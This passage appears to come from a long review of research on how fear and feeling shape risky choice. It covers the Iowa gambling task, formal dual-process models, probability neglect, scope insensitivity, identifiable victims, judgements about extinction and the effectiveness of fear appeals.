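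Hsee and Weber (1997) found a related pattern in how people predict others' choices. Students mostly preferred a sure gain of money to a risky one. They expected a particular student sitting across the room to be about as cautious as they were, but the average student on campus to be closer to indifferent about risk. Hsee and Weber suggested that people can project their own feelings onto someone they can see, but have trouble projecting them onto an abstraction.

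A study of sexual arousal by Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2005), which Rick and Loewenstein describe, comes closest to showing a direct conflict between feeling and judgement. Aroused men were less likely than other men to say that they would use a condom, but just as likely to accept that a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early. Arousal had changed their intentions without changing their beliefs about the risk. However, the emotion was not fear, and the men only said what they intended to do.

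#### The card game

Much of the argument for the power of fear rests on the Iowa gambling task, a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues used in 1997. Players try to win as much pretend money as they can by turning over cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50. The $100 decks also contain occasional losses so large that anyone who keeps drawing from them loses money overall.

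Some of the players had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. At first, these patients played like the healthy players, trying all four decks and avoiding the $100 decks right after a large loss. But they returned to those decks sooner than the healthy players did and often went bankrupt, although they apparently understood the game and wanted to win. Skin conductance recordings showed that after some experience of the game, healthy players began to sweat slightly just before they drew from a $100 deck, but the patients did not. Damasio concluded that the body normally supplies a warning signal, which he called a somatic marker, and that the patients chose badly because they lacked it.

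Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the brain damage could have caused the missing reactions and the bad choices separately. They added that fear helped only because the risky decks were losing ones. If the risky decks had been the better bet, players without fear would have done better. Baba Shiv, Loewenstein, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a repeated gamble that was favourable on average. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain took the gamble more often than healthy players and earned more.

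Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged a different part of the argument. Bechara and colleagues had reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks before they knew which ones were good, which suggested that their bodies were guiding them without their knowledge. Maia and McClelland repeated the game with healthy players and asked much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and some knew this before they acted on it. Rick and Loewenstein call the critique "particularly compelling". If players already know which decks are bad, their sweating may result from that knowledge and contribute nothing to the choice.

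Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients might keep choosing the $100 decks because they have trouble abandoning an early preference. Those decks look best until the large losses appear. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested that idea in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Reordering the cards would not remove a general inability to fear losses, so the card game supports the risk-as-feelings hypothesis much less than it seemed to in 2001.

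#### Other evidence, and the strength of the feeling

Later research has asked whether measuring feelings improves predictions of choice. *Models of affective decision-making* (2016) found that a model of people's feelings about gains and losses predicted their gambling choices better than existing models that used only the value of the money. People gave more weight to feelings about losses than to feelings about gains, although the feelings themselves were no stronger. But these feelings about winning or losing particular amounts are closer to anticipated emotions than to fear at the moment of choice. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* examines feelings during the choices themselves, and reports that people's changing level of arousal altered the risks they took as they went along.

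The strength of the feeling probably matters a great deal. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) tried to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests, as when a recovering addict relapses. His answer was that hunger, craving, pain and fear are easy enough to manage when they are weak but crowd out other considerations as they intensify. The 2001 article likewise suggests that mild emotions mostly inform judgement and that intense ones are more likely to override it. Most experiments have used mild emotions, for ethical reasons. So the claim that feelings prevail over judgement is most credible for visceral fear, and it applies less to people who feel only faint unease about a hazard.

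### A formal model

A verbal theory that says fear sometimes wins is hard to refute, since any choice can count as a victory for one side or the other. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, turned the idea into a mathematical model of choices about risk, delay and other people's welfare. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, restates the version for risk. The value of an option is the sum of a deliberative part and a weighted affective part:

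V = Σ p · u(x) + h(W, σ) · Σ w(p) · v(x, a)

The deliberative part is ordinary expected utility, calculated like an expected loss but with the utility u of each outcome x in place of the loss. The affective part differs from it in two ways:

- It replaces the probability p with w(p), which is 0 for an impossible outcome, 1 for a certain one and c + bp in between. Because c is positive, w(p) jumps as soon as an outcome becomes possible, and after that it rises more slowly than p does.
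- It replaces u(x) with v(x, a), which is the utility multiplied by a, the intensity of the feeling. For losses it also multiplies by λ, which is greater than 1 if losses loom larger than gains.

The weight on the affective part, h, falls with the person's willpower, W, and rises with the other demands on their attention, σ.

In this example with invented numbers, a hiker can cross a high rope bridge or take a long detour. She thinks that if she crosses, there is a 1% chance she will fall and lose 1,000 units of utility. We assume she loses nothing if she crosses safely. If she takes the detour, she will certainly lose 20 units. Let c = 0.1, b = 0.8, a = 1 and λ = 2.

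Under deliberation, the bridge is the better choice because its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, compared with 20 for the detour. The affective part replaces 0.01 with w(0.01) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108, so the bridge's affective value is 0.108 × 2 × (−1,000) = −216. The detour's loss is certain, so its affective value is 1 × 2 × (−20) = −40.

| | Deliberative part | Affective part | Total when rested (h = 0.02) | Total when exhausted (h = 0.1) |
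|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | −10 | −216 | −14.3 | −31.6 |
| Take the detour | −20 | −40 | −20.8 | −24.0 |

She crosses when she is rested but takes the detour when she is exhausted, although she still believes that the chance of falling is 1% and that the bridge is the better choice. The model reproduces the hypothesis's main claim, that behaviour can change while judgement does not. Fear in the model also responds weakly to probability. If the chance of a fall doubled to 2%, the deliberative loss would double, but w(p) would rise only from 0.108 to 0.116.

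One weakness of the model is that choices alone can't distinguish a mildly frightened, exhausted hiker (a = 0.2, h = 0.1) from a frightened, rested one (a = 1, h = 0.02). The model multiplies the intensity a by the weight h, so both hikers get the same totals. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure fear separately, or change a hiker's tiredness while keeping her fear constant. Bhatia and colleagues also did not specify the exact form of h, which gives the model more room to fit whatever people do.

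Diederich's more basic objection is that a model that adds two numbers doesn't explain when each process operates, though most dual-process theories emphasize that one is fast and the other slow. Such a model also produces a single value from two components, which makes it questionable to speak of two systems.

In one version of her alternative, preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. The affective process acts first, and deliberation then continues from the preference already built up. For the exhausted hiker, affect first moves her preference towards the detour at a rate of 0.1 × (216 − 40) = 17.6, and deliberation later moves it towards the bridge at a rate of 20 − 10 = 10. If she has to decide quickly, she will probably choose the detour before deliberation begins, but with more time she may cross the bridge. In the additive model she takes the detour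 however long she thinks, so an experiment that varied how long people had to decide could distinguish the two models.

Other theorists have modelled the affective part differently. The psychologist Kanchan Mukherjee's model, as described in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, leaves probability out of it and takes a simple average of how each outcome feels. A possible fall would then count as much in the affective part at 1% as at 50%. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), each system has its own function for ranking the options, so an option can be intuitively attractive and still have low utility. This variety suggests that the data are not yet enough to determine the form of the affective part.

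### Are there two systems, and is the amygdala one of them?

Many psychologists reject the two-system picture behind these models. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that its supporters rarely say what would make two systems separate. Sloman had pointed to cases in which people feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once. Keren and Schul replied that a single system could also produce contradictory answers.

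David Melnikoff and John Bargh, in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), questioned whether the features that supposedly define each system occur together. Supporters of the two-system view describe one type of process as unconscious, unintentional, effortless and uncontrollable, and the other as the reverse. Four features with two values each allow 16 combinations, and if there are only two types, nearly all processes should fall into two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh found no good evidence of this and many exceptions. Worry, for example, has features of both types. A man who lies awake thinking about his biopsy is conscious of his thoughts and exhausted by them, but he did not choose to have them and cannot stop.

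Diederich adds that researchers often decide which system produced a response only after they have seen it. For example, they tend to count a quick choice as intuitive, although people also choose quickly when a choice is easy. Neuroscientists have not settled whether decisions involve one system or two. Rustichini (2008), in *Dual or unitary system?*, concluded that the accumulating evidence supported both sides, partly because neither had a clear theory to test.

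These are good objections to a theory that requires two systems, but the risk-as-feelings hypothesis doesn't require two. It requires that fear and judged risk depend on partly different things and that both affect behaviour, which could be true of a single system with many inputs. The shock experiments, the joke-telling study and the comparison between choosing for oneself and choosing for others are equally informative whether the mind has one system or several.

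Loewenstein and colleagues used LeDoux's research on the amygdala to argue that feelings can bypass the cortex, but LeDoux later objected to this reading of such research. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), he and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine distinguished the brain circuits that produce defensive reactions, such as freezing and a racing heart, from those that produce the conscious feeling of fear. In their view, the amygdala belongs to the first group, and the feeling depends on the cortex. A threatening picture shown too briefly for people to see can activate the amygdala, yet they typically report no fear. Patients without a working amygdala can still panic when they breathe air rich in carbon dioxide.

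Inferring a mental state from the activity a scan shows in a brain area is called reverse inference. Volz and Hertwig (2016) recommend using it to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, unless researchers can measure how reliable it is. The amygdala also responds to things that frighten nobody, including pleasant ones, so activity there does not prove that a person is afraid.

If LeDoux and Pine are right, the claim that feelings can arise without deliberate evaluation needs rewording. Bodily reactions to a threat can begin before any deliberation, but the feeling of fear may require more of the brain than the short pathway. That feeling still need not depend on an estimate of risk. A person with a phobia may use her cortex to feel afraid and still believe that nothing will happen to her.

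### Fear from words alone

Vividness, nearness and preparedness all seem to make people more afraid of dangers they can see or have already suffered. People learn about many dangers only by being told, so it matters whether words alone can produce a fear response.

Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues tested this in *Activation of the Left Amygdala to a Cognitive Representation of Fear* (2001). They told volunteers in a brain scanner that they might receive an electric shock when a square of one colour was on the screen, and that a square of another colour meant they were safe. Nobody received a shock, but the volunteers sweated more and their left amygdala was more active when the threatening square appeared. Those with larger skin responses also tended to have larger amygdala responses. By LeDoux and Pine's standard, this shows a defensive reaction and not necessarily a feeling, but a verbal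 warning alone was enough to cause it.

Several features of the warning probably helped make it frightening. The threatened harm was to the volunteers' own bodies, easy to imagine, and only seconds away. The people who gave the warning were plainly able to inflict it, and the volunteers knew exactly when to be afraid.

Phelps and colleagues tested only the last of these. Because the two squares differed only in colour and in what the volunteers had heard about them, the difference in response must have come from the content of the warning and not from general nervousness about the scanner. The countdown experiments provide evidence about some of the other features. Monat's and Breznitz's volunteers also knew about the shock only from what an experimenter told them, and they reacted less when it was further off. In similar studies, people reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger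 shock, but its stated probability made little difference unless it was zero. Credibility and personal involvement seem likely to matter too, but these experiments kept both high throughout.

In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces* (2004), Andreas Olsson and Phelps later compared three ways of learning to fear a face. One group of volunteers received shocks while looking at it, another watched someone else receive them, and a third was only told that the face meant a shock was coming. When the volunteers could see the face clearly, all three groups had similar skin responses. When it flashed by too quickly for them to recognise, only those who had felt or watched the shocks still reacted.

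## Why fear barely responds to probabilities and death tolls

Experiments suggest that fear responds weakly to the probability of a harm. The evidence about the size of a harm comes mostly from sympathy and donations, which also respond weakly. In an expected-loss calculation, by contrast, doubling either the probability or the size doubles the result. If fear worked the same way, a forecast that became ten times worse would become far more frightening.

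### The stated chance of a shock

In the countdown experiments, the stated probability of a shock hardly affected volunteers' arousal unless that probability was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues cite four such studies from the 1970s and conclude that fear may respond to the possibility of harm more than to its probability.

These experiments are a limited guide to how people respond to rare dangers. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) point out in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* that the chance of a shock in Elliott's 1975 study was either 50% or 100%. People who have an even chance of a painful shock within minutes have good reason to be nervous, so it would not be very surprising if a certain shock made them only slightly more nervous.

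Weber and Hsee asked about feelings directly in a 1998 study of investments. Participants said what they would pay for each investment and how worried they would be while waiting for the outcome. Their prices depended on both the probabilities and the sums at stake. Their worry varied much less with the probabilities, and not significantly in statistical terms. Participants were predicting their worry, but the results agree with those of the shock experiments.

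Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear barely responds to probabilities because it responds to mental images. Someone who daydreams about winning the lottery imagines much the same thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, but imagines very different things for a prize of $10,000 and a prize of $10 million. Likewise, a person can picture a plane crash in detail, but the picture doesn't show how likely a crash is.

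Fear does respond when a probability falls to zero, because a person who knows that something cannot happen has no reason to picture it as a danger. Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat (1987) asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of poisoning from an insect spray. They would pay considerably more to lower the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second reduction prevents twice as many poisonings.

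### Twenty dollars or an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that people neglect probability more when an outcome arouses strong feeling. They asked participants for the most they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20, or a possible electric shock that would be brief but painful:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
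| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A person who paid the expected loss would offer 20 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $19.80 to avoid a 99% chance. People offered fairly close to these amounts to avoid losing the money, but their offers to avoid a shock were not proportional to its probability. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times as much.

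Avoiding the shock was therefore worth seven times as much as avoiding the $20 loss when both were unlikely, but only a little over half as much when both were nearly certain. Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern for pleasant outcomes. Students were more sensitive to probability when the prize was a $500 tuition discount than when it was a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Europe.

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on feelings. They argue that money is unusual because it is already a number. Anyone can work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, but it is hard to say what 1% of a shock would be. If so, people would respond weakly to the probability of almost anything other than money, including things they have no strong feelings about.

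The two explanations lead to different predictions about a dull object, such as a box of printer paper. If feeling is the cause, people should treat a chance of receiving the paper much as they treat a chance of receiving money. If the cause is the lack of a number, they should treat it more like a chance of the shock.

#### Choosing between side effects

Pachur and colleagues also compared outcomes that provoke strong feelings with losses of money, but they looked more closely at how people choose. In their first study, 40 students in Basel said what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a drug, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of causing these side effects. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they had named.

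Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs for A and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs for B, so B is the better choice. A student who ignores the probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes will choose A, because fever is less bad. Decision theorists call this rule minimax.

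The students chose the option with the better expected value 61% of the time when the losses were money, but only 49% of the time when the losses were side effects. On average, they reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions. Choosing at random would reverse about half, so these figures alone could mean that the side effects confused the students or that the prices they had named were unreliable.

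Other evidence makes it less likely that confusion is the whole explanation. When Pachur and colleagues fitted different rules to each person's choices, expected value commonly described choices about money, while minimax described more of the choices about side effects. In a later study, they recorded which information people looked at before choosing and found that people paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

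*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* examines whether strong feelings lead people to distort probabilities or to ignore them. The average prices in the shock experiment fit either explanation. A rise from $7 to $10 could mean that everyone responded slightly to the probability, or that most people ignored it while a few took full account of it.

#### The kiss that did not replicate

In Rottenstreich and Hsee's best-known experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories tested published findings. According to the replication record kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, the kiss was slightly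 less popular when it was uncertain (d = −0.08), the opposite of the original result.

The failure weakens the claim that feeling changes how people respond to probability, but it does not directly contradict the shock result, which the project did not test. Makani and colleagues (2024) list six laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions about outcomes that aroused strong feelings. These studies provide limited independent support, because one is Rottenstreich and Hsee's own paper and Pachur or his co-author Renata Suter led four of the other five.

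It is therefore fairly well established that people respond less to the probability of a shock or a side effect than to the probability of losing money, but it is unclear whether feeling is the reason. For catastrophes, both explanations predict a weak response, since mass death is upsetting and is not a sum of money. If McGraw and colleagues are right, it might help to work out the expected number of deaths and tell people, but if feeling is the cause, they would ignore that number too.

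### The same probability in different words

People sometimes give probabilities a lot of weight. Slovic and colleagues found that in gambles for small sums, probability influenced how attractive a gamble seemed 5 to 16 times as much as the size of the prize did. Their explanation is that people can tell at once whether a 7-in-36 chance is good, because they know that probabilities run from 0 to 1, but they find it hard to tell whether $9 is a good prize. Probability loses its influence when the outcome has a clear emotional meaning, as cancer does.

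The wording of a probability also matters. Slovic and two colleagues asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a mental patient. When another expert estimated that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When the expert put the chance at 20%, only 21% refused. In follow-up studies, the percentages made people think of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequencies made them imagine violent patients.

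Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that such images can outweigh a large difference in the numbers. People rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A forecaster might therefore alarm people more by rewording an estimate than by doubling it.

### Four pandas and 200,000 birds

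Estimates of risk also include the size of the harm, but concern tends to grow far less than the number of people or things at stake. This is called scope insensitivity. In a well-known 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and their average offers were about $80, $78 and $88.

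Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that when people say how much they would pay to save birds from oil, they are expressing an attitude in dollars rather than an economic valuation. On this view, people picture one bird covered in oil, however many the question mentions, and name a sum that reflects how bad that seems. The number of birds therefore has little effect on the answer.

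Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, tested whether feeling causes the insensitivity. They asked some students to imagine that a team had found one endangered panda, and others that it had found four. The team was collecting money to save them. A table showed each panda either as a dot or as a cute photograph. With dots, the average donation rose from about $12 for one panda to about $22 for four. With photographs, it was about $19 either way.

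The photographs made people more generous towards one panda but slightly less generous towards four. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who value something by feeling respond to whether it is there but hardly to how much of it there is, while people who value it by calculation respond more steadily to the amount.

#### A formula for the pandas

A simple formula expresses this idea:

V = A^α × S^(1−α)

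V is the value a person places on something, S is its scope (such as the number of pandas), and A is the strength of the feeling it arouses. The number α, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on feeling. Value is proportional to scope when α is 0, but depends only on feeling when α is 1, so the first panda raises it from zero and any more add nothing.

If α is 0.8, value grows as scope to the power 0.2. Saving four times as many pandas is then worth 4^0.2, or about 1.3 times as much. A catastrophe that kills 8 billion people has 8,000 times as many victims as one that kills a million, but it would seem only 8,000^0.2, or about 6 times, as bad. The table compares several exponents, with the feeling A held constant:

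| Power of scope | Value of four times the scope | Value of 8,000 times the scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure calculation) | 4 times | 8,000 times |
| 0.45 (roughly the dots) | 1.9 times | 57 times |
| 0.2 (an illustration) | 1.3 times | 6 times |
| 0 (roughly the photographs) | the same | the same |

These figures are not reliable measurements of how people feel about catastrophes, because the panda study compared only two quantities and nobody knows whether the same exponent would hold for billions of human deaths. Still, even the students who saw dots had an exponent well below 1, so a moderate reliance on feeling could remove most of the difference between how people respond to a disaster and how they respond to the end of humanity.

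Feeling is only one cause of the insensitivity. In *When is more better?*, Hsee, Xiao and Rottenstreich identify two others, which are that the quantity is hard to judge and that people have nothing to compare it with. Both were present in Hsee's dictionary experiment, and both are present in most forecasts of mass death. A newspaper reader who learns that a pandemic could kill 30 million people usually has no other forecast to compare it with.

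### Numbing

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) used the term psychophysical numbing for a loss of sensitivity as numbers grow. The difference between no deaths and one seems enormous, but the difference between 500 and 600 hardly registers. Slovic also adopted the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's broader term, psychic numbing, for the failure to feel much about mass suffering. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, for example, said that one man's suffering moved him deeply, but that he could discuss the destruction of great cities impersonally because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

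In one of the 1997 experiments, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people a year, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The second group required about 11 times as many lives saved for the same money, presumably because saving 9,000 people seemed a small achievement when 290,000 were at risk.

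Slovic and colleagues showed that proportions influence how strongly people support airport safety equipment. One group considered equipment that might save 150 lives in a crash landing, and another, equipment that might save 98% of 150 lives. The second group was much more supportive, even though its equipment would save fewer people. As with the gambles, people knew that 98% was close to the maximum, but they couldn't easily judge whether 150 lives was a lot.

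Numbing cannot explain all of these results. In the airport question, both versions involved almost the same number of lives, so a loss of feeling for large numbers would not make one more attractive than the other. The answers about the institute could also reflect a belief that a good programme should solve a sizeable share of the problem, which may be mistaken but doesn't require numbness.

### One child or three million

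If people's feelings don't increase in proportion to large numbers, a single person might move them more than a crowd. People do tend to give more to help a particular person than to help a group known only through statistics, which is called the identifiable-victim effect.

In 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published an influential study comparing donations for one identified child with donations for statistical victims. They paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read about food shortages that affected millions of people, including more than three million children in Malawi. In one experiment, the average gift was $2.38 for Rokia and $1.14 for the statistical victims. A third group read about Rokia together with the statistics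 and gave an average of $1.43.

The third result is surprising if people give to relieve need, because the statistics did not reduce Rokia's need. Small and colleagues thought the statistics had made people more analytical and so weakened their sympathy. They tested this by having some participants solve arithmetic problems before donating and others answer questions about their feelings. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.26 on average, compared with $2.34 from those who had answered questions about their feelings. Gifts to the statistical victims were low in both groups.

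Later evidence for this effect is much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect was clearest when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. It may therefore be real for charity appeals like Rokia's and small or absent for most others.

Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) reanalysed that meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and failures stay unpublished. They then repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no identifiable-victim effect. Participants offered about as much for the statistical victims as for the identified child.

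Unlike the original study, the replication used hypothetical donations, so nobody gave up any money. People may be equally generous to everyone when giving costs them nothing. But the sample was far larger than in 2007, and Maier and colleagues were right to ask for a large replication with real money before anyone treats the effect as established.

The replication casts doubt on the special power of a single face, but it still gives little reason to expect statistics to move the public. Participants who offer the same for one child as for millions show scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to the number of victims. The safest conclusion is that adding victims adds little to people's concern. The stronger claim, that a crowd arouses less concern than one person, has much weaker support.

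Most of this research measured sympathy or generosity, so it should be applied to fear with care. A woman who is afraid for her own life has reason to become more afraid as the death toll rises only because a higher toll makes it more likely that she and people she loves will be among the dead. It might be reasonable for her fear to stay the same as the toll rises, though it would be a mistake for her moral concern to do so. The donation experiments do not show whether fear for other people grows with their number.

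### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Human extinction would cause the largest possible death toll and prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because civilisation could recover from the first and might then continue for a very long time.

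Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's expectation in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity and one that killed everyone. Nearly all thought extinction was the worst outcome, and when asked separately, most agreed that humanity should try to prevent it. But fewer than a quarter of the Americans in the study's basic version found extinction uniquely bad, in the sense that the step from 80% dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from nobody dying to 80%.

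A person who counted every death accurately would agree with the majority, because the first step kills 80% of humanity and the second kills only another 20%. Numbness to large numbers therefore does not explain the majority's verdict. Extinction is uniquely bad only if people also count the future it would prevent, and most participants apparently did not think about that.

Other versions of the question support this interpretation. When the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone, nearly half of participants thought the final step was worse. The proportion was similar when the victims were zebras. It was about half when the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when humanity would otherwise have had an extremely good future.

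People can therefore see a special loss in extinction when they are prompted to think about the future. A forecast that "everyone will die" may not prompt this, because it draws attention to the deaths. Parfit's argument depends on future people whom nobody can picture individually, so a person could accept it completely and feel no more afraid. Schubert and colleagues measured moral judgements, not whether thinking about the future made anyone more frightened.

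### Too little fear and too much

An unlikely catastrophe with an enormous death toll is an especially bad case for feeling, because its seriousness depends on multiplying two numbers that both affect feeling weakly. The hiker's example from the previous section can be extended to show this. There, the affective weight of a probability p was 0.1 + 0.8p. If feeling also grows as the number of deaths to the power 0.2, three invented hazards compare as follows:

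| Hazard | Expected deaths | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of 1,000 deaths | 500 | 2.0 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 8 million | 9.6 |
| A 1-in-1,000,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 8,000 | 9.6 |

The second hazard has 16,000 times the expected deaths of the first but arouses only about five times as much feeling. The third is a thousand times less likely than the second but arouses the same amount of feeling. Someone who relied on these feelings would care far too little about the second hazard compared with the first, and would care equally about the second and third.

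A flat response to probability can therefore also produce too much fear. Slovic and colleagues use it to explain why public concern about nuclear power and traces of toxic chemicals does not fade when experts say the probabilities are very small. Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Once people have a frightening image in mind, learning that it is very unlikely to come true does little to reduce their fear.

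Experts' judgements can also be insensitive to how small a risk is. Slovic and colleagues asked members of the British Toxicological Society to rate quickly how good or bad each of 30 chemical items was, from benzene to aspirin. The toxicologists then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry. For 95 of the 97 toxicologists, the worse a chemical seemed, the riskier they thought the tiny exposure was, although one would expect them to rate all such exposures as about equally safe. They were judging risk, not reporting fear, but their answers show that a bad impression can persist even when the dose is tiny.

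People also tend either to treat a very small probability as zero or to give it too much weight, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted in 1979. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) found both responses in a laboratory experiment on insurance. When a loss was very unlikely, some participants would pay nothing to insure against it and others offered much more than the expected loss, so hardly any offers were near the average.

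This makes it hard to predict how a person will react to an estimated 5% or 10% chance of AI catastrophe. The two figures may frighten her about equally if she can picture the catastrophe, and neither may frighten her if she dismisses it as something that will not happen. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a policy that reduced its chance from 10% to 5% would prevent 400 million expected deaths. But she might feel no safer with the policy if she can picture the catastrophe, and see no need for it if she dismisses the danger.

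## Does fear lead people to protect themselves?

A lack of fear matters only if fear would have made people safer. Weber argues that it would, because worry pushes people to leave or change a dangerous situation, and people who are not alarmed take no precautions. For example, she notes that women worry more than men about financial risks, and that they also join voluntary pension plans in greater numbers and pay more into them.

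That fits her argument, but people who worry about a danger usually also think it is more likely or more serious. Those beliefs might explain their precautions, so researchers have compared how well worry and perceived risk each predict what people do.

### Feeling at risk and estimating the risk

Vaccination is a convenient test because it is a single act that lowers a person's own risk. Weinstein, Kwitel, McCaul and colleagues (2007) interviewed 428 students and staff at three American universities in the autumn, before that year's flu vaccine was available, and asked them early the next year whether they had been vaccinated. Answers to two questions about feeling at risk and feeling vulnerable correlated with later vaccination at 0.44. The correlation was 0.30 for four questions about how large the probability of flu was, and 0.25 for two that asked people to agree or disagree with statements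 about the probability. Squaring the correlations shows that feelings accounted for about 19% of the variation in vaccination, and the more predictive set of probability questions for about 9%.

The timing of the first interview mattered because people feel safer after a vaccination. A survey in January could find that vaccinated people felt least at risk and wrongly suggest that feeling at risk discourages vaccination. In *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) reviewed 34 studies of adult vaccination and blamed poor measurement and analysis for the impression that perceived risk has little to do with health behaviour.

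Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, followed 505 students and employees of a Hong Kong university from one flu season to the next. Again, feeling at risk predicted vaccination better than a judgement of probability did. But Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *Which measures of perceived vulnerability predict protective intentions*, still found little agreement about which measure predicts behaviour best, and suspected that the answer might depend on what people had been reading about their risk.

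These results do not prove that fear leads people to get vaccinated, because someone can calmly say "I feel vulnerable to flu." Many people also find it hard to put a number on a risk, so a question about feelings may simply be a better measure of their estimate. Anticipated regret was the best predictor in Weinstein and colleagues' study (0.45), ahead of both feeling at risk and worry, and someone can get vaccinated to avoid regret without being afraid of flu.

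### What happens when researchers raise the alarm

Experiments can show whether changing people's sense of danger changes what they do. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, combined results from experiments that had raised at least one of perceived risk, perceived severity, anticipatory emotion or anticipated emotion. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples, totaling 27,372 people, in experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into following advice by stressing the harm they will suffer if they don't.

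Both reviews report their results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. The last column below converts d into the share of the alarmed group that would score above the comparison group's average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

| What the experiments did | d | Share above the comparison average |
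|---|---|---|
| Fear appeals, all outcomes combined | 0.29 | 61% |
| Fear appeals that said the advice works or is feasible | 0.43 | 67% |
| Fear appeals that did not | 0.21 | 58% |
| Raised risk appraisal, effect on intentions | 0.31 | 62% |
| Raised risk appraisal, effect on behaviour | 0.23 | 59% |
| Raised risk appraisal and confidence in the advice, effect on intentions | 0.98 | 84% |
| The same, effect on behaviour | 0.45 | 67% |

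So alarming people does lead them to protect themselves more, but usually only a little. The figures for raised risk appraisals also slightly overstate how well campaigns would work, because Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments that failed to change how people saw the risk.

Neither review isolates the effect of fear. Sheeran and colleagues counted higher estimates of risk as well as stronger emotions. They did find that raising perceived risk had more effect when anticipatory emotion also rose, as Weber would predict. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, but only 71 of their 248 samples included a measure of fear. In those 71, the messages raised reported fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00), far more than fear appeals in general changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

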